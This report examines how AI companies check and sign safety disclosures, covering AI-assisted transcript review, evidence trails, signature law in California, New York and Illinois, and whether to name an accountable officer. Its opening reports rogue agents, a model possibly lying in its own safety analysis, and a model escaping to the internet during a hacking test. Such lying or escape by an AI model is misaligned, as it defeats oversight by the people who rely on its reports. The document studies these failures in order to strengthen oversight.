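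The Hugging Face investigation is the closest real trial of having an AI do the reading. Wijk and his two colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and estimate that they used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they did not notice Sol lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught it. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. That is a serious fault in a reader of safety transcripts, which are full of a model's own explanations for what it did.

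AI can still help with this work. A model can search every transcript for attempts to reach the internet or switch off a log, so that people can read the hits, and it can help decide what to read first. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026), an audit of models' reports on their own proposals in a search task, found that the models were systematically overconfident, even where their confidence ranked the proposals partly correctly. A safety officer could reasonably start with the transcripts a model ranks as most worrying, while giving little weight to its report that the rest are clean.

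The company can also measure how much its AI reader misses. Staff could hide 50 transcripts with known problems among the real ones. If the model flags 40 of them, it probably misses about a fifth of problems of that kind, though it may do worse on kinds nobody thought to plant. The officer's random sample should therefore include transcripts that the model did not flag.

### From the evidence to the disclosure

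Reading the findings in full starts with an index of every evaluation the company ran. Software should create each entry when a test begins, before anyone knows the result, and record the model version, the prompts, the tools and where the transcripts are stored. If the testing team compiles the list afterwards, it can forget a test or drop one. Tests use computing time, so someone outside the team can compare the index with the computing logs and ask about any run that has no entry.

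A *log of exclusions* lists every result the team threw out, who made the decision and why. Each entry should also answer the question "What else did this test reveal?" For the invalid hacking test, the answer would be that the model escaped to the internet. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A written question makes such knowledge harder to overlook, because someone has to answer it under their own name.

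Someone outside the testing team should draw the random samples, and the team should not be able to replace a transcript it finds embarrassing. Staff who disagree with a finding should write their own objection, because a manager's paraphrase would tend to soften it. The officer then adds a reply and leaves the objection in the file.

The officer and the lawyer go through the draft disclosure claim by claim. Kierans and colleagues point to aviation software, where the rules require documentation and traceability throughout a program's life so that auditors can check it. A disclosure needs the same kind of trail from each sentence to its evidence. For the company with 60 hacking evaluations, part of the check might look like this.

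| Draft sentence | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran 60 evaluations of hacking ability." | The index matches the computing logs | Keep |
| "In standard testing, the model did not reach our threshold." | 57 results below it; two crossings under stronger prompting | Add the crossings and the prompting |
| "We tested the model in an isolated environment." | The exclusion log records an open internet connection | Correct the sentence and report the leak |
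| "We judge the risk from internal use to be low." | The risk assessment, with one tester's written objection | Keep, and add the objection |

For each claim, they should also ask the engineers whether the evidence still describes the current model. Asking this at Boeing would have revealed that the company's description of MCAS, accurate in June 2015, was wrong by the time the training group relied on it.

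This check catches false sentences but misses results that the draft leaves out. So the officer also has to start from the index and the exclusion log and look for each important finding in the disclosure. If a threshold crossing is missing, the officer writes down why.

The company should keep the finished table after release. If testers repeat an evaluation three weeks later and the model does better, the officer can look up which sentences relied on the old result and correct them.

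## What a signature asserts, and what AI laws require

After the safety officer and the lawyer have checked a disclosure against the evidence, somebody has to sign it. The signature gives the regulator a person to contact. What the signer asserts depends on the words above the signature, and it varies widely between documents.

### Four things a signature can assert

In the earlier example, the head of policy at the company with 60 hacking evaluations signs the California summary without knowing that it falsely states that no threshold was crossed. Either she never asked, or she asked and the head of testing lied to her.

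By signing, the head of policy might assert only that the company *authorised* the document. A company secretary who signs a lease in this sense confirms that the board approved it, but doesn't vouch for the building's condition. The company would then be responsible for the false sentence, and the head of policy would have done wrong only if nobody had approved the filing or if she had no authority to send it.

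She might instead assert that the summary is true *to her knowledge*. She would then do wrong if she signed while knowing about the crossings. If the head of testing lied to her, she still told the truth, because her claim covered only what she knew, and she is usually just as safe from blame if she never asked.

A signatory who asserts *reasonable inquiry* claims that she took sensible steps to find out whether the document was true, and that she believes it is. If she asked nothing, that claim is false even if every sentence in the document is true. If she read the test reports, asked for every result above the threshold and got a convincing lie in reply, her claim is still true and the head of testing, who lied, is at fault. She could protect herself further by having him sign a written answer. Lawyers call such a statement from a subordinate a *sub-certification*.

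The most demanding assertion is that the company's *controls* work. These are the procedures, such as the automatic index of tests, that should bring a threshold crossing to the signatory's attention. Under this assertion, the lie itself counts against her, because the controls failed if one manager could hide two crossings from her, however many questions she asked.

Her blame for that failure depends on whether she tested the controls before vouching for them. She could check a random ten of the 60 runs in the computing logs against the index, but if the index lacked two runs, she would miss both 69 per cent of the time. With so few runs, she should have someone compare them all. Because no procedure can stop everyone who lies, a careful lawyer would have her assert that the controls gave "reasonable assurance" on a stated date.

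| Her signature asserts that | She never asked | She asked, and the head of testing lied |
|---|---|---|
| The company authorised the document | No wrong | No wrong |
| The document is true to her knowledge | Usually no wrong | No wrong |
| She made reasonable inquiry | Wrong, even if the document is true | No wrong, if she asked the right people and checked some of the answers |
| The company's controls work | Wrong | A false assertion; her fault depends on whether she had tested the controls |

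Legislators can attach any consequence to any of these assertions. The phrase "under penalty of perjury" makes it a crime to assert something falsely, but doesn't change what the person asserts. A law can also require an officer to sign a document but fine only the company if the document is false. Understanding any of the AI rules therefore requires knowing whom it binds, whom it names, and who signs.

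### California's attempt at personal certification

In 2024, California's legislators tried to make a senior officer accountable for a company's safety tests. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, mainly covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The April 16 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign a yearly *certification*, under penalty of perjury, that the company had followed the bill's safety rules. The officer had to send it to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division.

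The certification had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities, the outcome of the capability tests, and the risk that the company's safety protocol would not prevent harm. The officer would therefore have sworn to evaluation findings as well as procedures. At the company with 60 evaluations, a chief technology officer who knew about the two crossings would have risked prosecution by swearing that the model stayed below the threshold.

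The April text also exempted a developer from most of the bill's duties if it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in its model. To claim this exemption, the developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. If it did so after training, it also had to include its test methods and results. The text did not specify who had to sign these certifications.

A company that claimed the exemption by an honest mistake could correct it by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it met the bill's other requirements. But an exemption counted as unreasonable if the company had overlooked a foreseeable risk, including one that a rival with a comparable model had already identified. A company's inquiry therefore had to cover what other developers had found.

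Under California's perjury law, prosecutors generally have to show that a person stated something material that they knew to be false. But if a person states something without qualification and doesn't know it to be true, the penal code treats it like a statement they know to be false. An officer who signed without any idea whether the certification was true could therefore not easily plead ignorance, though one who sincerely believed a false certification would have had a defence, even after careless checking. The maximum sentence for perjury is four years.

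In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) asked the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee to remove criminal penalties and terms like "perjury" from the bill, calling them "not essential" to the bill's main aims. The company listed this as a minor request. It objected more strongly to letting the state sue over a company's precautions before anyone had been harmed. Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

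That experience bears on whether an officer should sign, though Anthropic did not use it to argue against a signature. An officer can swear to a test score with some confidence, but it is much harder to swear that the company complied with a rule when the people who wrote it can't agree on what it means. In the letter, Anthropic still accepted that the state should be able to act against a company that made materially false statements about its safety protocol.

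Wiener dropped the perjury clause in August. Nathan Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill. The certifications became "statements of compliance", and companies would send them to the attorney general because the amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division. Calvin wrote that the bill now created no new criminal liability and that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency covered the statements.

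The officer's signature remained. The exemption was removed, as the California State Assembly's committee analysis had proposed, and its certifications were removed with it.

The version that the California Legislature passed at the end of August still required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign every year. The first statement was due within 30 days after the model's first use outside training and testing, so a company could release a model before anyone signed for it.

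Unlike the April version, the passed version also required each statement to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance. The description had to include the materials the officer had reviewed, the testing that supported the statement and contact details for any outsiders the company had relied on. This brought the signature closer to certifying that the officer had made a reasonable inquiry, rather than just stating what the officer knew. An officer who had read only a ten-page summary would have had to say so, and the attorney general could have asked why. Investigators could have checked an officer's claim to have read all 60 test reports against the company's file-access records.

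But the bill set no minimum for what the officer had to read. A chief technology officer could have met that part of the requirement by truthfully stating that they had reviewed a two-page memo.

The consequences were also weaker than in April. The state could seek a civil penalty only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could be up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model at the bill's $100 million cost threshold, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. Without such harm or threat, the attorney general could still seek a court order over a false statement. The developer would have paid any penalty, not the officer, because the duty to submit the statement fell on the developer.

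The passed version also required companies to designate senior personnel to make sure that employees and contractors followed the safety protocol. From 2026, companies also had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would assess the "designation and empowerment" of those senior personnel, and the lead auditor would sign to certify the results.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive and largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom did not mention the officer's signature, and he wrote that consequences for bad actors must be severe, clear and enforceable. The veto is therefore poor evidence that California rejected personal certification on its merits.

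### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law is close to what Anthropic had proposed in 2024. A large developer must write, publish, and follow its own safety framework, and must not misrepresent whether it is following it. Companies get 15 days to report an incident, which Anthropic had asked for in place of SB 1047's 72 hours.

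SB 53 places its obligations on the developer. According to the act's text in AGORA, a large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure it carries out its safety processes. A company could meet this requirement by describing a committee. The act does not require the company to name a person in charge of the framework or have anyone sign the quarterly summaries on internal use. If the head of policy sends a false summary, SB 53 penalises the company rather than that person.

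The New York State Senate's first version of the RAISE Act, from March 2025, required an annual outside audit signed by the lead auditor. It also required the auditor to assess the company's senior safety personnel, in almost the same wording as SB 1047. Legislators removed the audit before they passed the bill.

The version legislators passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), kept one duty concerning people. A company's safety protocol had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". The company had to publish the protocol but could redact it to protect employees' privacy, so the public might never have learned who these people were. The attorney general could have found out by requesting a copy with only the redactions that federal law required.

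That duty would have given the state someone to question. It did not require a signature, and "personnel" could have meant several people who each assumed another had read the test reports.

Governor Hochul signed this version in December 2025 with an agreement that legislators would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement came on March 27, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a tracker's entry on the law, gives March 19 as the date the original took effect. If that date is right, then for about eight days New York companies were legally required to designate senior safety personnel.

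The New York State Senate's 2026 amendment replaced the whole article. The new version removes the duty to designate senior personnel and instead requires a company's framework to describe in detail how it handles "internal governance practices", the phrase from SB 53. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

The amendment also changed the ban on false statements. The original banned companies from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in their safety documents. The new ban drops "knowingly" and copies SB 53's good-faith exception. A company that carelessly files a false statement it believes is true would not have violated the original ban, but can now be fined. The new ban also doesn't mention omissions, so a company that leaves out two threshold crossings violates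 it only if the omission makes something else in the document misleading.

The new article does require some names in the disclosure statement, which lists three contacts. A large developer must file the statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement must also give the developer's business names, addresses and main owners. A private company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, or has done so in the past five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information materially changes. Failing to file, or to correct false information, can cost $1,000 a day.

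Someone at the company will have to prepare this form, and the state office that receives it can decide its format. The office could add a signature line without new legislation. But the signer would vouch only for an address and a list of shareholders, so the state would learn nothing about whether the model can break into a network.

The office's power to make rules is more promising. The office may consider further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. Its parent, the Department of Financial Services, already requires executives at banks and insurers to sign a yearly cybersecurity filing, so its staff know how such a rule works. It is unclear whether the new power allows the office to make an AI executive certify test results, and a company that didn't want to sign would probably argue that a certification is not "information".

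### Illinois and the auditor's signature

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires a signature on an assessment of a company's safety work. Under the version filed on May 19, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the lead auditor, who is from outside the company, must sign to certify the results of the yearly audit.

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Legislators took this clause almost unchanged from SB 1047 and the first RAISE text. Both of those bills also required the company to designate such people, but the May text of SB 315 does not, so an auditor could find that the company has designated no one.

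If nobody is in charge of safety, the auditor could call that a weakness in the company's controls. It would not clearly be a breach, because the text only requires the framework to describe internal governance practices. But the company must publish a summary of the audit findings and a redacted copy of the report, and few executives would want the public to read that nobody is in charge of safety, so most companies will probably designate someone before the audit.

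"Empowerment" may prove the more useful word, because an auditor could check whether the designated person can open the raw transcripts, delay a launch, or speak to the board without the chief executive present. A senior safety officer with access only to summaries would fail that test.

Of the people who sign, the lead auditor comes closest to asserting reasonable inquiry. The audit report has to describe the audit's methods and the information the auditors reviewed, much as SB 1047 required of the signing officer. It also has to list everyone who worked on the audit, but it does not have to name any employee of the AI company.

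The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with one section of the act. That section covers the framework, the system card, the quarterly summaries and the ban on misleading statements, so the auditor has reason to compare what the company disclosed with what it found. Incident reports come under a different section, so the audit doesn't cover them.

The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it published. It may restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to read the files on its premises. It cannot make the auditor's fee depend on the result. But a yearly audit comes too late to correct a summary that an official in Springfield read nine months earlier. Under the May text, only the developer faces penalties, whereas SB 1047 also had penalties for auditors.

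### Federal proposals

A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also rely on outside auditors. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the federal testing centre CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to check whether large developers follow their frameworks and whether those frameworks are good enough to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

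That second judgment goes further than Illinois's audit. If a company perfectly followed a weak framework, an Illinois auditor could report that it complied, but a federally licensed auditor would have to say that the framework was inadequate.

The auditors would report to CAISI and could refer violations to the US attorney general, or to state attorneys general who had opted in. CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or used obsolete methods. But nobody could sue an auditor over losses caused by a model it had audited, so a careless auditor would mainly risk losing its licence.

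The summary describes no certification by an officer of the AI company, though the drafters were evidently willing to require a senior person's signature for staffing. Before a temporary fellow can do AI work for a federal agency, the fellow and the head of the agency must both sign a statement that the fellow will not perform inherently governmental functions.

The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. It would probably affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If Congress passed the draft as summarised, companies would face fines of up to $1 million a day, a far greater threat than Illinois's $3 million per violation, but they might no longer need the auditor's signature that Illinois requires.

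The framework for the voluntary testing scheme under the June 2026 executive order was still unpublished in September, so outsiders can't tell whether a participating company has to name a responsible person or have someone sign for the test results it hands over. Someone at each participating company must know, since a company needs to see the terms before it can agree to them.

Two other sets of voluntary commitments, Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice and the White House Accord of September 2026, concern how companies organise their safety work.

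### Who is bound, who is named and who signs

| Rule | Status | Takes effect | Party bound | Person named | Signature | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 text | Later amended | Never | Developer | Senior personnel | Chief technology officer or above, under penalty of perjury | 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30%; prison for perjury |
| SB 1047, as passed | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | Developer and auditor | Senior personnel | Chief technology officer or above; lead auditor | For developers, 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if there was harm or an imminent threat |
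| SB 53 (California) | In force | January 1, 2026 | Developer | None | None | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, original | Replaced March 2026 | March 19, 2026, by Digital Policy Alert's count | Large developer | Senior personnel | None | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, amended | Signed March 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Developer | Three contacts | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
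| SB 315 (Illinois), May 2026 text | Act signed in 2026 | Disclosure statement 2027; audits 2028 | Developer | Three contacts | Lead auditor | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Not enacted | Developer and licensed auditor | None in the summary | None by a company officer in the summary | $1 million a day |
| Federal testing framework | Voluntary, unpublished | Finalised August 2026 | Companies that take part | Not public | Not public | Not public |

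Of the bills and laws whose terms are public, only SB 1047 would have required a company officer to sign for what the company's evaluations found. The three later state laws all put the duty on the company, and any individuals they name within it are there to answer the regulator's questions.

Illinois restored the auditor's signature that New York's legislators had removed, and the federal draft would give auditors a harder question to answer, so there has been no steady retreat from personal responsibility. The objections also varied over time. Anthropic's letter objected to the threat of perjury but not to the signature, while Hochul objected to vague obligations in the RAISE Act generally. Neither objection explains why SB 53 has no signatory.

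Even someone who signs nothing can go to prison for up to five years under a long-standing federal statute if they knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. That would cover an employee who lied to CAISI's testers about the two crossings, even in a voluntary scheme. But the government has to prove what the person knew, so the head of policy who never opened the test reports would face little risk under this statute unless prosecutors could show that she had deliberately avoided the truth.

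A company can close that gap itself by making a commitment that state law would then enforce. For example, its published framework could require the safety officer to read every finding before each quarterly summary goes out, and to sign a statement of what she read and whom she asked. If the company later sent a summary that the officer had never seen, California could seek a penalty against it for breaking its own framework, even if the summary was entirely true. New York could do the same under the amended RAISE Act.

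The company could drop the promise later, but doing so would almost certainly count as a material modification, so it would have to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

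## The case for one named accountable person, and the objections

A company that promises to have its safety officer read and sign for every summary gives one person a duty that state law places on the whole firm. An *accountable officer* is a named senior person, whatever their job title, who answers for the accuracy of the company's safety disclosures. The first argument for appointing one is that it can be hard to find anyone to blame when a disclosure is false.

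### The problem of many hands

The false California summary, which stated that no evaluation had reached the danger threshold, could have come about in small steps. The testers put the two crossings in an appendix. A risk analyst who thought the stronger prompting was unrealistic wrote that the model stayed below the threshold "in standard testing". An editor cut those three words to save space, and the head of policy signed. In that case, nobody would have meant to mislead the state, and it would be hard to say who was at fault.

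The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he wrote, that it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the results. He thought the two usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group, both distort the idea of responsibility. He defended personal responsibility instead. In *Restoring Responsibility*, which reprints the paper, his test is whether people caused an outcome and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

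More people are responsible under that test than the phrase "many hands" suggests, because Thompson rejects several common excuses. The editor might argue that someone else would have cut the words anyway. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, answers that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everyone, and then no one is responsible. The head of policy might plead ignorance, but that excuses her only if her ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. She is responsible even if she did not foresee this particular cut, because she should have known that summaries tend to omit qualifications.

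Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also think that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible. Elsewhere, they distinguish a "responsibility void", where no individual is responsible for an outcome, from "fragmented" responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for the false summary looks fragmented, since the analyst is responsible for a judgment about prompting, the editor for a careless cut and the head of policy for not asking.

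But Thompson concedes that even after investigators have blamed everyone they fairly can, the harm may be far larger than the sum of the faults. For example, the trivial mistake of cutting three words could lead a state that relies on the resulting sentence to make a very serious one.

Thompson's solution is for an organisation to appoint particular people to watch over how it works and fix its weak points, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time if they neglect this. He admits the irony that this creates more hands, though with more precisely defined duties. An accountable officer in such a post would answer for whether the company had a reliable way of getting a threshold crossing from a test report into a summary. The editor would still answer for the cut.

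### The argument in five steps

1. A disclosure passes through many people before it reaches a government.
2. When people share the duty to check it, each of them checks less carefully.
3. One named person who expects to answer for the disclosure will inquire into whether it is true.
4. That person can get the facts and stop the filing.
5. So naming one person makes disclosures more accurate.

Anyone who has followed a result from the transcripts to a filing can accept the opening claim. The next three need evidence, and the conclusion could be false even if all of them were true, because several careless checkers may catch more errors than one careful checker.

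### What sharing does to effort

Psychologists call the weakening of personal duty in a group *diffusion of responsibility*. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O’Mahony, describes the best-known experiment on it, published by John Darley and Bibb Latané in 1968. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with recorded voices that they took to be other students. One of the voices seemed to have an epileptic seizure. The more people the students thought were listening, the longer they took to report it. A 1981 review of such studies found that people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75 per cent helped when alone, compared with less than 53 per cent in groups.

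Later research qualified the finding. In one study, women said they would be more likely to intervene in an attack if they were with other women. A 2019 article, also called *Bystander Effect*, reports that security-camera footage from several countries suggests that large groups are much more helpful in real emergencies than psychologists had thought.

Reviewing a draft is more like routine checking than like hearing a seizure, so experiments on checking are a better guide. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. Their tasks included checking 144 reports from an automated system against raw data. People who believed they were solely responsible fully checked 112 reports on average. Those who believed a crewmate was checking the same reports fully checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Two crewmates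 together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone, although an experiment this small could easily have missed a real advantage.

A follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), measured how many of the system's failures people caught. People who worked in pairs and expected feedback only on the team's result individually found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair together did no better than one person. When they expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

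*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) did not find the effect when people searched simulated X-ray images for rare targets. Two inspectors who could not see each other's results each worked as hard as a lone inspector. Together they found 71 per cent of the targets, against 40 per cent for someone working alone. In a second experiment, the later inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the earlier one. Later inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for earlier ones, but they were not significantly quicker than people working alone, and pairs still found more targets than lone inspectors did.

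People may also pay less attention when a machine has already done the check. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people inspected circuit boards after a robot that was right about 95 per cent of the time. On average, they found 3.3 of the five defects the robot had missed, while people working alone found 4.2. Those who followed the robot had searched almost all of each board, so they apparently looked without concentrating.

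Sharing a check therefore weakens it only in some conditions. The risk is highest when nobody will know who did what, or when a reviewer can see that someone reliable has already looked. Many companies circulate drafts with each reviewer's approval visible to the next. They could reduce the problem with little extra work by having two people each compare the draft with the evidence before seeing the other's comments.

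### A model of shared checking

If *n* people check a draft independently and each has a probability *p* of catching a given error, the probability that at least one catches it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Who checks | Each person's chance of catching the error | Chance that someone catches it |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 90% | 90% |
| Five people | 30% | 83% |
| Five people | 40% | 92% |
| Two people | 67.5% | 89% |
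| Five people | 67.5% | Over 99% |
| One officer and four colleagues | 90% for the officer, 30% for each colleague | 98% |

One officer who catches 90 per cent of errors does better than five people who each catch 30 per cent, but worse than five who each catch 40 per cent. The results are equal at about 37 per cent. If each of the five would also catch 90 per cent when working alone, sharing the job would have to reduce that rate by almost three-fifths before the single officer did better.

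The fall of about a quarter in the chemical-plant experiments would leave each person at 67.5 per cent. Two such people would do about as well as the lone officer, which fits the 2018 result, and five would do much better.

Effort might fall further in a bigger group. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation from Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article on guarding nuclear sites. If each added person lowers individual reliability by about 15 per cent, crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. They do not rule out a substantial benefit from more guards, and Bunn notes that Sagan accepts this.

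Reduced effort alone is therefore a poor reason to rely on one checker. A better reason is that the five people in the model may not catch errors independently. If they all read the same ten-page summary, they will all miss whatever it leaves out. If one error in five can't be detected from the summary, they can catch at most 80 per cent of the errors, however hard they work.

An officer who reads the full findings does not face that limit. Five people could also read them, but at 17 days each that would take 85 days of staff time for every model, and few companies would pay for it. Companies can give one person the time and access to read everything.

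The accountable officer can have colleagues check too. If she catches 90 per cent of errors and four colleagues each independently catch 30 per cent, together they catch about 98 per cent. Their help might make her careless, but the total would stay above 90 per cent unless her own rate fell below about 58 per cent.

Catching an error is useless if nobody raises it, and raising it shortly before a launch can be unpleasant. Economists call this kind of situation a *volunteer's dilemma*, in which one person has to take on a burden for everyone's benefit. In the standard theory, each of *n* people stays silent with a probability *q* that makes speaking up and staying silent equally attractive. If speaking up is a burden of size *c* and each person gains *b* when somebody does it, then *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*. When the burden is one-fifth of the benefit, the chance that nobody speaks up is 4 per cent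 with two people and 13 per cent with five.

*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested this in a laboratory. Individuals did volunteer less often in larger groups, but the chance that nobody volunteered fell as groups grew, contrary to the theory. The fear that five reviewers would all notice the crossings and keep quiet therefore has less support than it might seem, although the participants were not risking their careers.

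### Whether a named person will inquire

In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) gave students and commercial pilots automated aids in simulated flights. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the aids were more likely to check them and made fewer errors. But conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so the feeling may not have caused the checking.

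*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly change their performance. Only pilots who said they had internalised it performed better, so a company should not expect much from adding a name to a form.

A company can do more by ensuring that the officer expects questions about her own work, since people in the chemical plant made an effort again when they expected individual feedback. The board could pick three sentences from each disclosure, without warning, and ask her for the evidence behind each. She should also certify that she made a reasonable inquiry, and not only that the disclosure is true as far as she knows, because otherwise she would have a reason to avoid learning about problems.

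The feedback result supports naming every checker as much as naming one. Participants in that experiment worked in pairs and tried harder because each expected an individual result. A company could do the same for all its reviewers by recording which claims each one checked. It would still need one person to answer for the whole disclosure, because a result left out of the draft may not fall within any reviewer's share.

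The conclusion that naming one person improves accuracy holds only if that officer has access to all the facts, enough time and the power to hold a filing back. If the testing team can refuse the officer the transcripts, or the chief executive can send a summary over her objection, she will answer for things she could not prevent. Even when those conditions are met, the evidence comes from laboratory tasks that lasted about an hour. Industries that already make executives certify documents provide a harder test.

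### The objections

Critics could object that the officer will become a scapegoat. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. After an accident, a person who had little control over the system may take the blame and so protect the system's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A clogged filter, a kind of problem managers had known about and ignored, set off a chain of failures in which a valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, so operators had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Press coverage focused on their errors, although the control room's poor design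 had misled them.

An accountable officer could end up in the same position. If her index of tests omits two runs, she may sign a false summary in good faith, and the company can then dismiss her without fixing the index. *When no one is responsible* (Karimova and LeMay, 2026) makes a similar point about organisations generally, that people often blame individual leaders for failures with structural causes.

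The answer to this objection is to give her the good information and real control that the operators lacked. She should also record every request she makes for access or for a repair to the system. If an executive refuses her request for the computing logs, the record will show that the executive is also accountable. These measures protect her only if the company takes the role seriously. A company that wants a scapegoat will appoint someone weak, and an outsider, such as the Illinois auditor who assesses the "empowerment" of senior personnel, would have to notice.

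A single officer is also a single point of failure. She may be ill in the week of the launch, misread a result or be too friendly with the chief executive. A trained deputy can cover for her when she is ill, and independent reviewers will catch many of her mistakes, as the model shows. Her loyalty to the chief executive is a harder problem because she could overrule the reviewers, so they need a way to reach the board without going through her.

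A more serious problem is that an officer who is accountable for false statements, but not for omissions, has a strong incentive to be brief and vague. "We assessed the model's hacking ability and judged the risk to be low" is much safer for her than a list of 60 results, any of which could contain a mistake. The company's lawyers would probably advise her to send the short version.

Naming an officer makes disclosures vaguer unless a rule also fixes what they must contain. A vague EU Model Report would breach the rules on its contents. California has no such rules for its confidential summaries, so adding only a personal signature could well make them emptier. Legislators who require a signature should therefore list the required contents in the same law and make the officer answer for material omissions.

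No one person is expert enough to vouch for tests of virology, hacking and deception. But Thompson argues that we should be as precise about what people are responsible for as about who is responsible. The officer can vouch that the disclosure matches the company's findings, while a virologist signs for the soundness of the virology. The officer doesn't need a biology degree to notice that a summary leaves out two crossings, but might need one to notice that the testers used an outdated laboratory protocol. If the virologist doesn't mention the protocol, the officer may not know to ask.

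Finally, good people may refuse the job. Careful candidates will see the danger of taking blame without power, which may leave the company with people who are reckless or don't understand the risk. A standard of reasonable inquiry gives the officer some protection. The company can also pay for her legal defence, and she will want protection if she refuses to sign. If three strong candidates turn the job down because they would not be allowed to see the raw transcripts, the board should change the job before continuing the search.

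### Who else could answer

The chief executive is a strong candidate to sign. Nobody at the company can withhold a document from the chief executive or send a filing over their objection, and a boss is much harder to scapegoat than a subordinate. A chief executive who had to sign would also be less likely to understaff the safety team.

Chief executives rarely have time to read the findings in full, so they would rely on signed statements from subordinates, and someone else would still make the inquiry. They could more honestly sign for what they know first-hand, which is that they gave the accountable officer everything she asked for and did not change her wording.

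Having several officers sign for separate parts makes the best use of their expertise. The head of biology would vouch for the biology tests and the head of security for the hacking tests, and neither could claim not to understand their own field. But a problem that involves more than one part could be missed. Whoever signed for containment might never have seen the internet leak in the invalid hacking test, because the result was in the hacking file. That officer and the one who signed for the hacking tests could both sign truthfully, and the leak would go unreported. Separate signatures work well if one more person, the accountable officer, answers for whether the parts fit together and whether anything is missing.

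If the whole board had to sign, its members would surely demand better information than they get now. Directors can also dismiss the chief executive, and those from outside the company are more independent. But when ten directors sign together, each can rely on the others' approval instead of checking the disclosure carefully. An officer also needs someone to answer to, and directors who have signed the disclosure themselves will find it awkward to punish her for its errors.

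Under the state laws in force, only the company is accountable. This has several advantages. The company can pay compensation and reform itself, as Thompson acknowledges, and fining it does not single out an employee who may have done little wrong. People may also talk more freely when nobody is trying to assign blame. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, chose not to blame individuals, and one of its chairmen later said that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart".

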